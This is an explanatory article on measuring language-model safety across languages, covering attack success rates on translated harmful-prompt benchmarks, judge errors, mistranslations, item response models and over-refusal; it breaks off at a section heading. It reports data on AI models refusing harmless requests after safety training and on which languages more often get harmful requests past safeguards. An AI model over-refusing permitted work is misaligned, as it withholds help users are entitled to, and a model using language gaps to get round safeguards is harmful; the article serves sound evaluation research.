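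Translating prompts into more languages reduces the uncertainty in a result less than adding the same number of new prompts would. Nine translations of 315 prompts yield 2,835 answers but only 315 different requests, and if the model fails a request in Korean, it is more likely to fail the same request in Thai. Miller recommends treating all versions of a question as one cluster. On a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the 2,500 versions as separate questions and 1.62 points when accounting for clusters. Another way to get an interval that accounts for this is to resample the prompts many times by computer, keeping all translations of a prompt together, and measure how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases.

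### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

The interval from 17% to 82% doesn't account for both runs using the same prompts. A paired comparison matches each prompt's result in one run with its result in the other. Prompts that are safe both times or unsafe both times don't affect the gain. The rest go from unsafe to safe ("fixed") or from safe to unsafe ("broken"). The absolute gain is the number fixed minus the number broken, divided by the total number of prompts.

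McNemar's test, a common test for paired verdicts, calculates how often such an imbalance would occur by chance if each changed prompt were equally likely to have moved in either direction. If unsafe answers fell from 23 to 9 because DPO fixed 14 prompts and broke none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. If DPO instead fixed all 23 and broke 9 others, the split would occur by chance about once in 50 times. The totals are the same in both cases, so only prompt-by-prompt verdicts can distinguish them.

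Prompts can also be paired across languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful English prompts and four rewritten versions of each, including a Chinese translation. GPT-4o mini's ASR was 7.6% in English and 13.5% in Chinese. It gave unsafe responses to 24 prompts only in Chinese and to 2 only in English, a split far too uneven to be explained by chance.

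In the *Translational Note* experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, 8 to the same prompts in Swahili and 5 in Tagalog. Since English had no failures, the prompts that were safe in one language and unsafe in the other split 8 to 0 for Swahili and 5 to 0 for Tagalog. Chance would produce a split this one-sided about once in 128 times for Swahili and once in 16 for Tagalog, so only the Swahili result is fairly convincing on its own.

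To test transfer, a researcher can combine the two kinds of pairing by subtracting each prompt's improvement in Thai from its improvement in English. The average of these differences over all prompts is the transfer gap. Its standard error, calculated from the same differences, accounts for requests that are hard in both languages. Miller calls the extra precision from pairing "free" because it requires no more data.

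### Asking the same question several times

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A model can therefore refuse a request once and comply the next time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that classifying prompts from a single answer each gets 7.6% of them wrong. It recommends at least three answers per prompt, and at least ten for deployment decisions.

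*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* used ten answers per prompt and found that models were least predictable in low-resource languages. Results from a single run are therefore noisiest in these languages, where transfer is also most uncertain.

Repeated answers reduce only one kind of noise. In Miller's notation, the variance of an average score is

(V + W ÷ K) ÷ n,

where V is the variance between prompts, W is the average variance between answers to one prompt, K is the number of answers per prompt and n is the number of prompts. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where prompts range evenly from always failed to always passed, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. After that, only more prompts help. Ten answers to one prompt also don't count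 as ten prompts, so the researcher should average them first.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model much less random, but Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer 40% of the time at the normal setting might then count as safe, which would hide a risk to users. Zero temperature also may not remove all the noise. *The Instability of Safety* reports that the verdict changed for 7.8% of prompts at that setting, against 19.4% at a temperature of 1. However, Zhou and colleagues repeated 370 prompts five times at zero temperature on two models, and no prompt that was safe at first became unsafe. The two studies may differ because of their models, prompts or judges.

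A developer can check the noise in a test by running it twice on the untrained model and calculating the "gain" between the two runs. The true gain is zero, so any difference is noise, and a real gain has to be clearly larger.

The developer also needs a rule for combining several answers to the same prompt. One option is to report the average share of unsafe answers. Another is to count a prompt as a failure if any of its answers is unsafe, which is useful when the concern is attackers who keep trying. The two rules can give very different results, since a prompt with a 5% chance of an unsafe answer has about a 40% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing such measures to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. A gain is meaningful only if the "before" and "after" figures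 use the same rule, prompts, judge and settings.

### Unsafe in Thai, given safe in English

Some studies, including one that covers 79 languages, use a conditional rate. They take only the prompts that the model answered safely in English and report what share of them drew an unsafe answer in the other language:

conditional rate = prompts safe in English but unsafe in Thai ÷ prompts safe in English.

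This is appealing because it excludes prompts the model fails on even in English, so any remaining failures seem to be due to the language.

The conditional rate is flawed because random failures also look like a language effect. Suppose a model answers unsafely 10% of the time in every language, independently of its answers in the others. Out of 1,000 prompts, it answers 900 safely in English and 90 of those unsafely in Thai. The conditional rate is 10%, although the model is equally safe in both languages.

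Similarly, for about 13% of all the prompts in Zhou's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded safely to the original English but unsafely to at least one of the four rewritten versions. Yet each of the four versions had a lower ASR than the original. The 13% shows that the model's behavior varies with the form of a request, but it doesn't mean the original English was the safest form.

The conditional rate is even less suitable for measuring a gain, because training changes which prompts are in the denominator. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, a model fails 200 in both English and Thai, and another 50 in Thai only. The conditional rate is 50 out of the 800 prompts it handles safely in English, or 6%. Safety training then cuts the failures to 50 in English and 200 in Thai, and all 50 prompts that still fail in English also fail in Thai. The ASR in Thai has fallen from 25% to 20%, but the conditional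 rate has risen to 150 out of 950, or 16%, because English improved more than Thai.

Calculating the rate in the opposite direction as well helps distinguish a real gap between languages from random failures. In the example with independent failures, 10% of the prompts safe in Thai are unsafe in English, the same rate as in the other direction, so there is no gap. For GPT-4o mini in Zhou's data, 7.0% of the prompts safe in English were unsafe in Chinese, but 0.6% of those safe in Chinese were unsafe in English. That difference is evidence of a real gap between the two languages on those prompts.

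## What can make a measured gain misleading?

Error bars and paired tests account for chance variation, but they can't correct a safety test that errs in the same direction every time. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs), and a larger sample satisfies neither. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates should estimate quantities that make sense to compare, with the same meaning of "unsafe", the same kind of prompts and the same rules for counting attempts. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate should measure the quantity it is meant to estimate. A precisely defined test can still fail this condition, as in their example of a test that calls an answer unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", which has nothing to do with safety.

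A team that tests one model before and after training usually meets the first condition, because it can keep the prompts, the judge and the definitions fixed. The second condition is harder to meet, especially in languages that the model, the translator or the judge handles badly.

### Nonsense counted as unsafe

Qin and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B without any Swahili and then tested it on MultiJail's 315 Swahili prompts. The attack success rate fell from 94.92% to 63.81%, but the final rate overstates how often the model gave unsafe answers, because it counts invalid answers, or nonsense, as successful attacks. An appendix splits the 63.81% into 57.14 points of invalid answers (180 answers) and 6.67 points of unsafe ones (21 answers). The other 114 answers were safe.

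The appendix separates unsafe answers from invalid ones only for the trained models. Before training, 16 answers were safe and 299 were not, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 299 were unsafe and how many were invalid, so the true safety gain is unknown. The table shows how much the gain depends on the missing number, using two invented starting points and three ways of treating invalid answers.

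| Treatment of invalid answers | ASR after training | ASR before, if 21 answers were unsafe | ASR before, if 200 answers were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsafe | 63.8% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Count them as safe | 6.7% | 6.7% | 63.5% |
| Leave them out | 15.6% | 56.8% | 92.6% |

The first method shows a gain of 31 points whether the untrained model gave 21 unsafe answers or 200. Training did not reduce the number of unsafe answers if the untrained model gave 21, and the 31 points leave out most of the improvement if it gave 200.

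The other two methods are also biased. Counting nonsense as safe rewards a model for being unable to write Swahili. Leaving nonsense out, the third method, is biased because training changes which answers remain. It shows a gain of 41 points even though there were 21 unsafe answers both before and after training. Training turned nonsense into refusals, so more answers were counted and the unsafe share fell.

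All three methods are in use. Neuwinger and colleagues count only unsafe compliance as a success, which in effect treats nonsense as safe. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* treats invalid answers as missing data, which matters little there because only 0.7% of its responses were invalid or missing. Studies also differ on whether answers in the wrong language are invalid, which raises the same problem.

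Results for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, give a rough idea of how the failures split between unsafe answers and nonsense. Qin and colleagues report a starting ASR of 99.05% in Swahili, whereas Bu and colleagues report 30.8% for the same model and prompts. Both teams report 7.30% in English, so the most likely explanation is that Bu's team counted only unsafe answers. If so, about two thirds of the starting failures in Qin's Swahili test were nonsense. The better of Qin's two training methods left 5.7% of answers unsafe, so the real safety gain would be about 25 points, not the 66-point drop in ASR. This estimate is approximate because it combines two separate experiments.

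In the one printed example for Qwen-3-8B, the untrained model mistook a question about sexual exploitation for one about wedding money, then repeated a meaningless Swahili phrase. After training, the model's English reasoning flagged the request as possibly illegal or harmful, but its Swahili answer was still incoherent, and neither answer would have helped anyone do harm.

Swahili also distorts the model's average. Over all ten languages, Qwen-3-8B's ASR fell from 21.7% to 9.9%, a relative reduction of 54%. Without Swahili, it fell from 13.5% to 3.9%, a relative reduction of 71%. Reporting the safe, unsafe and invalid shares separately in each language, for both versions of the model, would fix this.

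### Incomprehension counted as refusal

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't fulfil it, and evaluators may mistake this failure for caution. That mistake makes a model look safer in its weakest languages. For example, 25 of the original 100 prompts in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* were about copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. The model reproduced lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The paper left these prompts out of its results because they measured ability instead of safety.

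Incomprehension could also have explained one of the more surprising results in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, that xAI's Grok models were less safe in English than in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. The researchers used another model to check 50,400 answers per language for signs of incomprehension, such as a request to translate the prompt or a reply unrelated to it. These signs appeared in 4.0% of the Javanese answers, 1.8% of the Swahili, 0.7% of the Bengali and 0.6% of the English. Removing these answers, along with requests that the provider had blocked, raised the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 16.1% in Javanese and from 22.0% to 22.3% in English, which was still clearly the least safe of the four languages.

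This check catches only failures that are visible in the response. A model might refuse because it recognised one alarming word in a Javanese sentence, without understanding the rest, and the check would count that as a genuine refusal.

Safety training can itself cause this error by damaging the model's command of a language. When Qin and colleagues applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning to Llama 3, its average ASR on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 8.5%. Its average score on a translated version of the MMLU exam also fell, from 48% to 18%, and its score on the Yoruba version fell from 31% to 3%. Guessing among the exam's four options would give about 25%, so the model was probably often failing to produce a usable answer. One of their own methods reduced the ASR to 2.0% and left the average exam score at 48%.

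Qin's team counts nonsense as failure, so breaking a model does little to improve its ASR. In a study that counts only unsafe answers, a broken model can appear safer, so such a study particularly needs to test general ability in each language before and after training.

### Refusing harmless requests

ASR doesn't measure over-refusal, so detecting it requires harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues built such prompts for up to 60 languages by replacing only the dangerous words in harmful requests with innocent ones. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B, had the same average ASR of 0.4% on the translated harmful prompts, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts, while Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%.

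The same team's training results show that over-refusal can accompany a gain. Both measures in this table are averaged across languages and use prompts derived from HarmBench.

| Model and stage | ASR | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, as released | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| after DPO as well | 2.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 15.9% | 4.5% |
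| after supervised fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| after DPO as well | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo became much safer but also far less willing to answer ordinary questions. Llama had a similar safety gain with almost no lasting increase in over-refusal, so a large safety gain doesn't have to make a model over-refuse.

Prompts labeled harmless can be mislabeled too. When safety experts fluent in 11 languages checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often disagreed because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. Some of Olmo's new refusals may have been correct. The sample was small, with one or two raters in each language, but it suggests that the refusal rates overstate over-refusal.

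English results don't show whether a model behaves the same way in other languages. Suppose safety training includes many harmful requests in Bengali and few ordinary ones. The model might learn to refuse anything in Bengali that mentions money or medicine, while still treating such requests sensibly in English. Its attack success rate in Bengali would fall just as it would if the model had learned to recognise harm, and only tests with harmless Bengali prompts could reveal the difference.

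Neuwinger's team reports over-refusal across languages. Qin and colleagues mention tests on harmless queries but don't report the results. Their general knowledge and mathematics exams don't measure over-refusal, because a model that over-refuses would still answer questions that don't look dangerous, such as algebra problems.

### Faults in the test prompts

Some of MultiJail's translations are faulty, even though native speakers produced them. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali compared all 315 prompts in their language with the English originals. Of the 945 translations, they rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable faults in another 66, so 106 (11%) had a problem.

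Among the 50 items that a statistical model marked as most anomalous, meaning unexpectedly unsafe in one language, six of the faults were severe mistranslations. By chance, that group would have contained about two poor translations. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and illegal drugs became medicine. In Chinese, a question about spiking someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

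These faults made the models look less safe in these languages than they were. Models answered the softened questions more readily than the originals, and the judge still labelled some of the answers unsafe. A prompt that loses its harmful meaning can also make a model look safer than it is, if the judge labels the answer safe.

Four of the six mistranslations were in Bengali, where they could change the ASR by at most 1.3 points. That hardly matters for a model that starts at 35%, but it matters more after successful training. In Qin's best run, Llama 3's Bengali ASR was 2.2%, or seven answers. Across all prompts, translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in how much less safe a prompt was in one language than expected. Bad translations therefore seem to distort the results for particular prompts but not to explain the general differences between languages.

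Even a well-translated prompt may not be equivalent to the original. Native speakers examined 30 anomalous prompts with perfect translations and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One asked for a named person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

Some prompts were not clearly harmful even in English. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to rate how harmful each English prompt looked, and it rated 45 of the 315 (14%) as benign or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. Refusing such a question counts as safe, so if the judge labels a helpful answer unsafe, a model that learns to over-refuse will appear to have become safer. The 14% is approximate because it comes from one model's ratings, but it is large compared with many reported gains.

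Other test sets may be cleaner. When GPT-5.5 labelled the 500 English prompts that Qin and colleagues took from PKU-SafeRLHF, it called 481 harmful, 15 ambiguous and 4 benign. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used a simple check for machine-translated prompts. It translated every prompt with a second system too, and kept only those on which the two translations roughly agreed. This changed the unsafe rate in each language by at most 2.4 points, but the rates were only 7% to 11%, so 2.4 points is a sizeable share.

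### Errors by the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the "oracle", an imaginary perfect application of the definition of an unsafe answer. Researchers want to know what the oracle would find, but they have only the judge. If the judge's error rates are the same before and after training, the effect on a gain is easy to calculate:

measured gain = true gain × (1 − share of unsafe answers missed − share of safe answers wrongly flagged).

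Suppose the true gain is 20 points in both English and Javanese. In English, the judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and flags 5% of safe ones, so the measured gain is 17 points. In Javanese, it misses 30% and flags 10%, so the measured gain is 12 points. The study would report a 5-point transfer gap that doesn't exist. If the judge's error rates are the same before and after training, they shrink the measured gain. But training can also change the style of a model's answers in ways that alter the error rates, and then the measured gain may be too large.

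There is some evidence that judges do worse in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* compared its judge, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators on 30 answers per language and with judges from Anthropic and Google on 945 answers per language. Both columns give kappa. The resource levels are those of Deng and colleagues.

| Language | Resource level | Judge and humans | Three judge models |
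|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Italian | High | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Vietnamese | High | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | High | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Korean | Medium | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Thai | Medium | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | Low | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Bengali | Low | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Javanese | Low | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The judge models tended to agree less in lower-resource languages. Agreement was lowest in Javanese and Bengali, although it was slightly higher in Swahili than in Chinese. This tendency fits the finding in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* that judges were noticeably less accurate in Igbo.

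The human column is less informative. With 30 answers, few of them unsafe, one or two disagreements change kappa a lot. Also, native speakers assessed only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the rest. Those three languages are among the four with the lowest agreement, so the perfect score in Swahili may partly reflect the lack of an evaluator who knew the language.

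The human check by Qin and colleagues has the same weakness, because its five annotators read English translations. They labelled 1,956 answers and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. They agreed with one another least often about invalid answers (90%, against about 96% for safe and unsafe ones). The Swahili result depends on that category, and machine translation may make broken Swahili look more coherent than it is.

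Scoring the same answers with different judges shows which conclusions depend on the judge. Qin's team had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, re-score the answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Llama 3's average ASR fell sharply with every judge: from 15.8% to 1.8% with GPT-4o, from 12.2% to 1.7% with GPT-5.5, and from 15.3% to 2.2% with GLM-5.2.

Comparisons between training methods depended more on which model did the grading. With GPT-4o as the grader, rDPO, a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrong preference labels, scored 6.4%, and the better of Qin's two methods scored 1.2%. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 1.4% and 1.2%, so the advantage shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 0.2.

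A judge from the same family as the tested model may also rate it too highly. Neuwinger and colleagues warn about this for GPT-OSS-20B, because their judge is a GPT-OSS model. They also found that an early judge, used to check their prompts, sometimes produced reasoning that described a prompt as harmful and then returned the opposite verdict. They fixed this by asking the judge for a yes or no on each criterion and combining the answers in code.

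### A checklist for a published gain

1. Are the "before" and "after" figures from the same prompts, judge, settings and definition of an unsafe answer? Figures from two different papers often fail here.
2. Does the paper give the safe, unsafe and invalid shares for each language, both before and after training?
3. Did the model keep its general ability in the language where its ASR fell?
4. How often does each version refuse harmless prompts in that language, and did people confirm that the prompts are harmless?
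5. Did speakers of the language check the translated prompts, and is the gain larger than the share of faulty or harmless ones?
6. Did speakers of the language label a sample of the original answers, and how many did they label?
7. Does the gain survive a change to a judge from another developer?

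## How can model, language and prompt effects be separated?

A model may comply with a harmful request in Javanese for at least three reasons. The model may be unsafe in every language, models in general may be less safe in Javanese, or this particular request may be unusually hard to handle in Javanese. An attack success rate (ASR) combines all three effects. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, can estimate them separately, but only with assumptions that the data can't confirm.

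### Ability and difficulty

If two pupils each score 70% on different exams, the scores don't show which pupil is better, because one exam may have been easier. Item response theory deals with this by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale. In the simplest version,

probability of a correct answer = logistic(ability − difficulty).

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. It gives 27% for −1, 50% for 0, 73% for 1 and 88% for 2. A test-taker therefore has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their ability.

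Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. A question that most people answer incorrectly gets a high difficulty, and a person who answers such questions correctly gets a high ability. A common extension also estimates each question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

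To apply this to safety, researchers treat language models as the test-takers, harmful prompts as the questions and safe answers as the correct ones. "Ability" then means a tendency to answer safely, and a "difficult" prompt is one that often gets unsafe answers.

### Adding languages

Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, added terms for language:

probability of a safe answer = logistic(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

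| Symbol | One value for each | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | model | the model's general safety |
| δ (delta) | model and language | how much safer this model is in this language than θ suggests (negative if less safe) |
| β (beta) | prompt | how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | language | how much harder prompts in general are in this language |
| τ (tau) | prompt and language | how much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond γ |
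| α (alpha) | prompt | discrimination: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English. The parameter θ is therefore the model's safety in English, and θ + δ is its safety in another language.

For a model with θ = 2 and δ = 0 and a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0, the probability of a safe answer in English is logistic(2), or 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.5, where this prompt has τ = 1, the probability falls to logistic(2 − 1.5), or 0.62. The language effect alone would lower it only to 0.82, so most of the fall is specific to this prompt.

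### Is the language hard, or the prompt?

The answers alone can't determine γ and τ. If γ for Javanese rises by 1 and every τ in Javanese falls by 1, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of how test questions behave in different groups, illustrates the problem with five questions. The table adapts the review's numbers to five prompts in Javanese.

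| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total extra difficulty (γ + τ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| τ, if γ is 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| τ, if γ is 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

Two explanations fit the answers equally well. Javanese may be moderately hard (γ = 0.5), with two prompts that are unusually hard in it, or very hard (γ = 1.3), with four prompts that are unusually easy in it.

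Researchers can choose between the two versions by using anchors, which are prompts they assume have a τ of zero. γ must be 0.5 if prompt 1 is the anchor and 1.3 if prompt 5 is. They can also assume that exceptions are few and choose the γ that gives the smallest total of the τ values, ignoring their signs. That total is 1.4 for the first version and 2.6 for the second, so they would choose the first. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes this kind of assumption as essential for most methods that don't start with known anchors. But if most of the five prompts had been unusually hard in Javanese, the assumption would have been false and the estimate of γ too high.

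Zhang and colleagues used both approaches. They treated 40 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as anchors, with τ close to zero in every language. For the other 275, they used a "horseshoe" prior, a starting assumption that most τ values are near zero and a few are large. Standard methods of choosing anchors had failed, partly because a prompt could be stable in one language but not in another. One method rejected every prompt. They therefore devised a more lenient rule.

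Zhang's team tested this rule on simulated data, where they knew which prompts were exceptions. In one test, half the prompts were exceptions, with the mix of harder and easier ones that the real data seemed to have. Of the anchors the rule chose, 27% were exceptions, compared with about 50% for a random choice. When all the exceptions were harder, 60% of the chosen anchors were exceptions, which is worse than choosing at random. The team calls the test with the realistic mix a check of self-consistency, because that mix came from a fit that already relied on these anchors. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anchor Point Selection* that researchers can't check with real data whether the choice of anchors worked.

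The relative difficulty of many prompts may change between languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated maths and general knowledge questions to about 100 open models. After they allowed for the overall difficulty of each language, an average of 48% of the maths questions and 32% of the knowledge questions were still significantly harder or easier than in English. The share was 69% for knowledge questions in Swahili, so it would have been wrong to assume that only a few of those questions changed. Safety prompts may vary less, since nearly all of them call for the same response, but nobody has shown that they do.

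Dhar's team also found discrimination much less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means all the languages rank the questions identically, the maths questions scored 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Zhang's formula uses one discrimination value, α, per prompt for all ten languages. If discrimination varies as much for safety prompts, some of that variation will show up as τ.

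How the formula divides the effects is also partly a convention. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, gives each question the same difficulty in every language and treats all differences between languages as differences in the model's ability. In Zhang's terms, it has no γ or τ, so δ includes both effects.

### What 1.9 million answers showed

The 61 configurations in Zhang's study came from 16 models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them tested at four randomness settings. Changing the setting hardly changed a model's θ, so the configurations are less varied than 61 separate models would be. The models were mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the team left out open models because of cost.

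Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language. The proportion was similar (6 of 16) when the team counted each model once, and it barely changed when they used another language as the reference. Without step-by-step reasoning, xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

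Zhang and colleagues don't know why this happens. MultiJail's prompts were written in English, so they may be more effective in English. The team considers this unlikely to be the main reason, because only some developers' models show the pattern and because it also appears on XSafety, which other researchers built differently. Whatever the cause, the level of safety in English is a poor target for such models, because a Grok model could match it in Bengali by becoming less safe.

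Safety on MultiJail was also mostly one-dimensional, meaning that models that were safer on one of the 18 harm categories tended to be safer on the others. This supports giving each model a single θ, which would be a poor summary if, for example, refusing requests about theft were unrelated to refusing requests about self-harm.

This applies only to direct harmful requests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted similar item response models to eight safety benchmarks, which also covered truthfulness and over-refusal. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between language models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Language models that did well on two of the main tests of harmful requests tended to do badly on a test that rewards answering harmless ones,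 with correlations of about −0.7. A high θ on MultiJail could therefore mean that a model is good at recognising harm, or that it refuses many requests whether or not they are harmful.

### Prompts that are harder in one language

To find prompts with an unusual problem in a particular language, Zhang's team counted those whose τ was larger than the absolute value of that language's γ. This was true of 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages.

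The cut-off is higher in languages with a larger γ, so these percentages depend on more than the prompts. The average size of τ has no cut-off. Javanese still ranks first on this measure, at 0.89, but Swahili ranks sixth of the nine languages, at 0.60, behind Korean (0.78) and Vietnamese (0.65). The evidence that prompt-specific problems are concentrated in low-resource languages is therefore fairly strong for Javanese and weak for Swahili.

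The largest gaps were mostly in categories of physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest values of τ, those for theft averaged 4.0, the highest of any category. But at least eight of the 18 theft values come from one question, about hot-wiring a car, asked in different languages. Without those eight, the theft average is 2.1, lower than in most categories. The hot-wiring question was one of the prompts with a faulty Bengali translation, although translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ overall.

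Language and harm category together explain about 8% of the variation in τ, so τ mostly reflects individual prompts. The estimates are quite repeatable, with a correlation of 0.90 between two halves of the data, but they depend on the choice of reference language. When the team replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, any two versions of the list of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries. A developer could use the list to decide which translations to check first, but it isn't a definitive list of weak spots.

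### Predicting answers in a new language

If the formula captures something real, it should predict whether answers the researchers left out when fitting it are safe. Zhang's team measured this with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen safe answer from the left-out set a higher chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

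| Basis of the prediction | Random answers left out | One language left out | One developer's models left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the same model | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Average for the same language | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Average for the same prompt in the same language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Formula without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full formula | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

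When a whole language is missing, there are no averages for that language, so predictions based on them fall to chance. The formula still scores 0.875, because it uses the other nine languages to estimate which models are safer and which prompts are harder. The comparison slightly favors the formula, however, because the team did not try each prompt's average across the other languages, a simple baseline that was still available and might have done well.

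When all of one developer's models are missing from the data, a simple lookup predicts their results better than the full formula does, scoring 0.863 against 0.834. For a prompt in Thai, for example, the lookup predicts that the developer's models will do about as well as other developers' models did on the same prompt in Thai.

The AUC of 0.875 measures how well the formula orders answers, so it doesn't show that the formula can predict how safe models will be in a new language. All the answers in that test are in one language, so raising or lowering all the formula's predictions without changing their order would leave the AUC unchanged. For instance, if the true chance of a safe answer were 70% for easy prompts and 40% for hard ones, predicting 95% and 80% would give the same AUC as predicting the true figures. The formula also can't estimate γ for a language without any answers. The team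 compared predicted levels with actual ones only in the test that left out random answers. For left-out languages, their appendix on prediction reports only AUC.

A developer could therefore use the formula to predict which prompts are most likely to fail in Tamil, but not how often models fail in Tamil. To learn that, the developer has to collect some answers in Tamil, though a short test may be enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each prompt according to the model's previous answers. With about ten such prompts, they estimated the full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts. They caution that a new language would need its own calibration.

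### Using the model to locate a safety gain

Zhang's team did not compare any model before and after safety training, so their results describe gaps between languages rather than gains from training. Medical researchers have extended item response theory to measure the effect of a treatment. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed 24 antidepressant trials that used a 17-item depression scale. They estimated the drugs' average effect and each item's deviation from it. The deviations were typically almost as large as the average effect.

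A similar extension for safety training could add three terms to Zhang's formula:

- g, the general gain, as measured in English
- h, the extra gain in another language (negative if the gain is smaller there)
- z, the extra gain for one prompt in one language

After training, the probability of a safe answer would be logistic(α × [(θ + δ + g + h) − (β + γ + τ − z)]). If h is zero, the gain transferred fully to that language. If h equals −g, none of it transferred, except perhaps on individual prompts with a positive z.

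In the earlier example, the chance of an unsafe answer was 12% in English and 38% in the other language. Suppose training adds g = 1, with h and z both zero, so that the chance falls to 5% in English and 18% in the other language. The absolute gain is larger in the other language (20 points against 7), and the relative gain is larger in English (60% against 52%), but the two gains are equal on the logistic scale used in the formula. Using this scale is also a choice, but it lets us compare languages that started at different levels without favouring the one with more room to improve.

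Fitting this would take more data than most training experiments produce. Testing one model before and after training gives only two test-takers, far too few to estimate the difficulty of hundreds of prompts. Even with up to 192 models, Fonseca Rivera's team had to add constraints to get stable estimates. Researchers could pool before-and-after results from many experiments, or take α, β, γ and τ from a larger study and estimate only the changes. Zhang's values may not be suitable, since they come from closed models and most published training experiments use open ones.

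Leaving out z would make fitting easier, but the results would look more certain than they are. In Gilbert and colleagues' simulations, ignoring differences between items made standard errors up to 50% too small. Including z makes γ and τ hard to tell apart again, because a smaller gain throughout Javanese looks the same as a smaller gain on every Javanese prompt. Researchers would again need anchors, this time prompts on which they can assume training helped equally in every language, apart from h.

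## Does safety training in one language carry over to others?

Most experiments on this question add safety training to models that already have an unknown amount of it. In the RefusEU study, Krasnodębska and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with models that other developers had modified not to refuse. They then taught the models to refuse again in selected languages and measured how far the refusals spread to others.

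### Teaching refusals again

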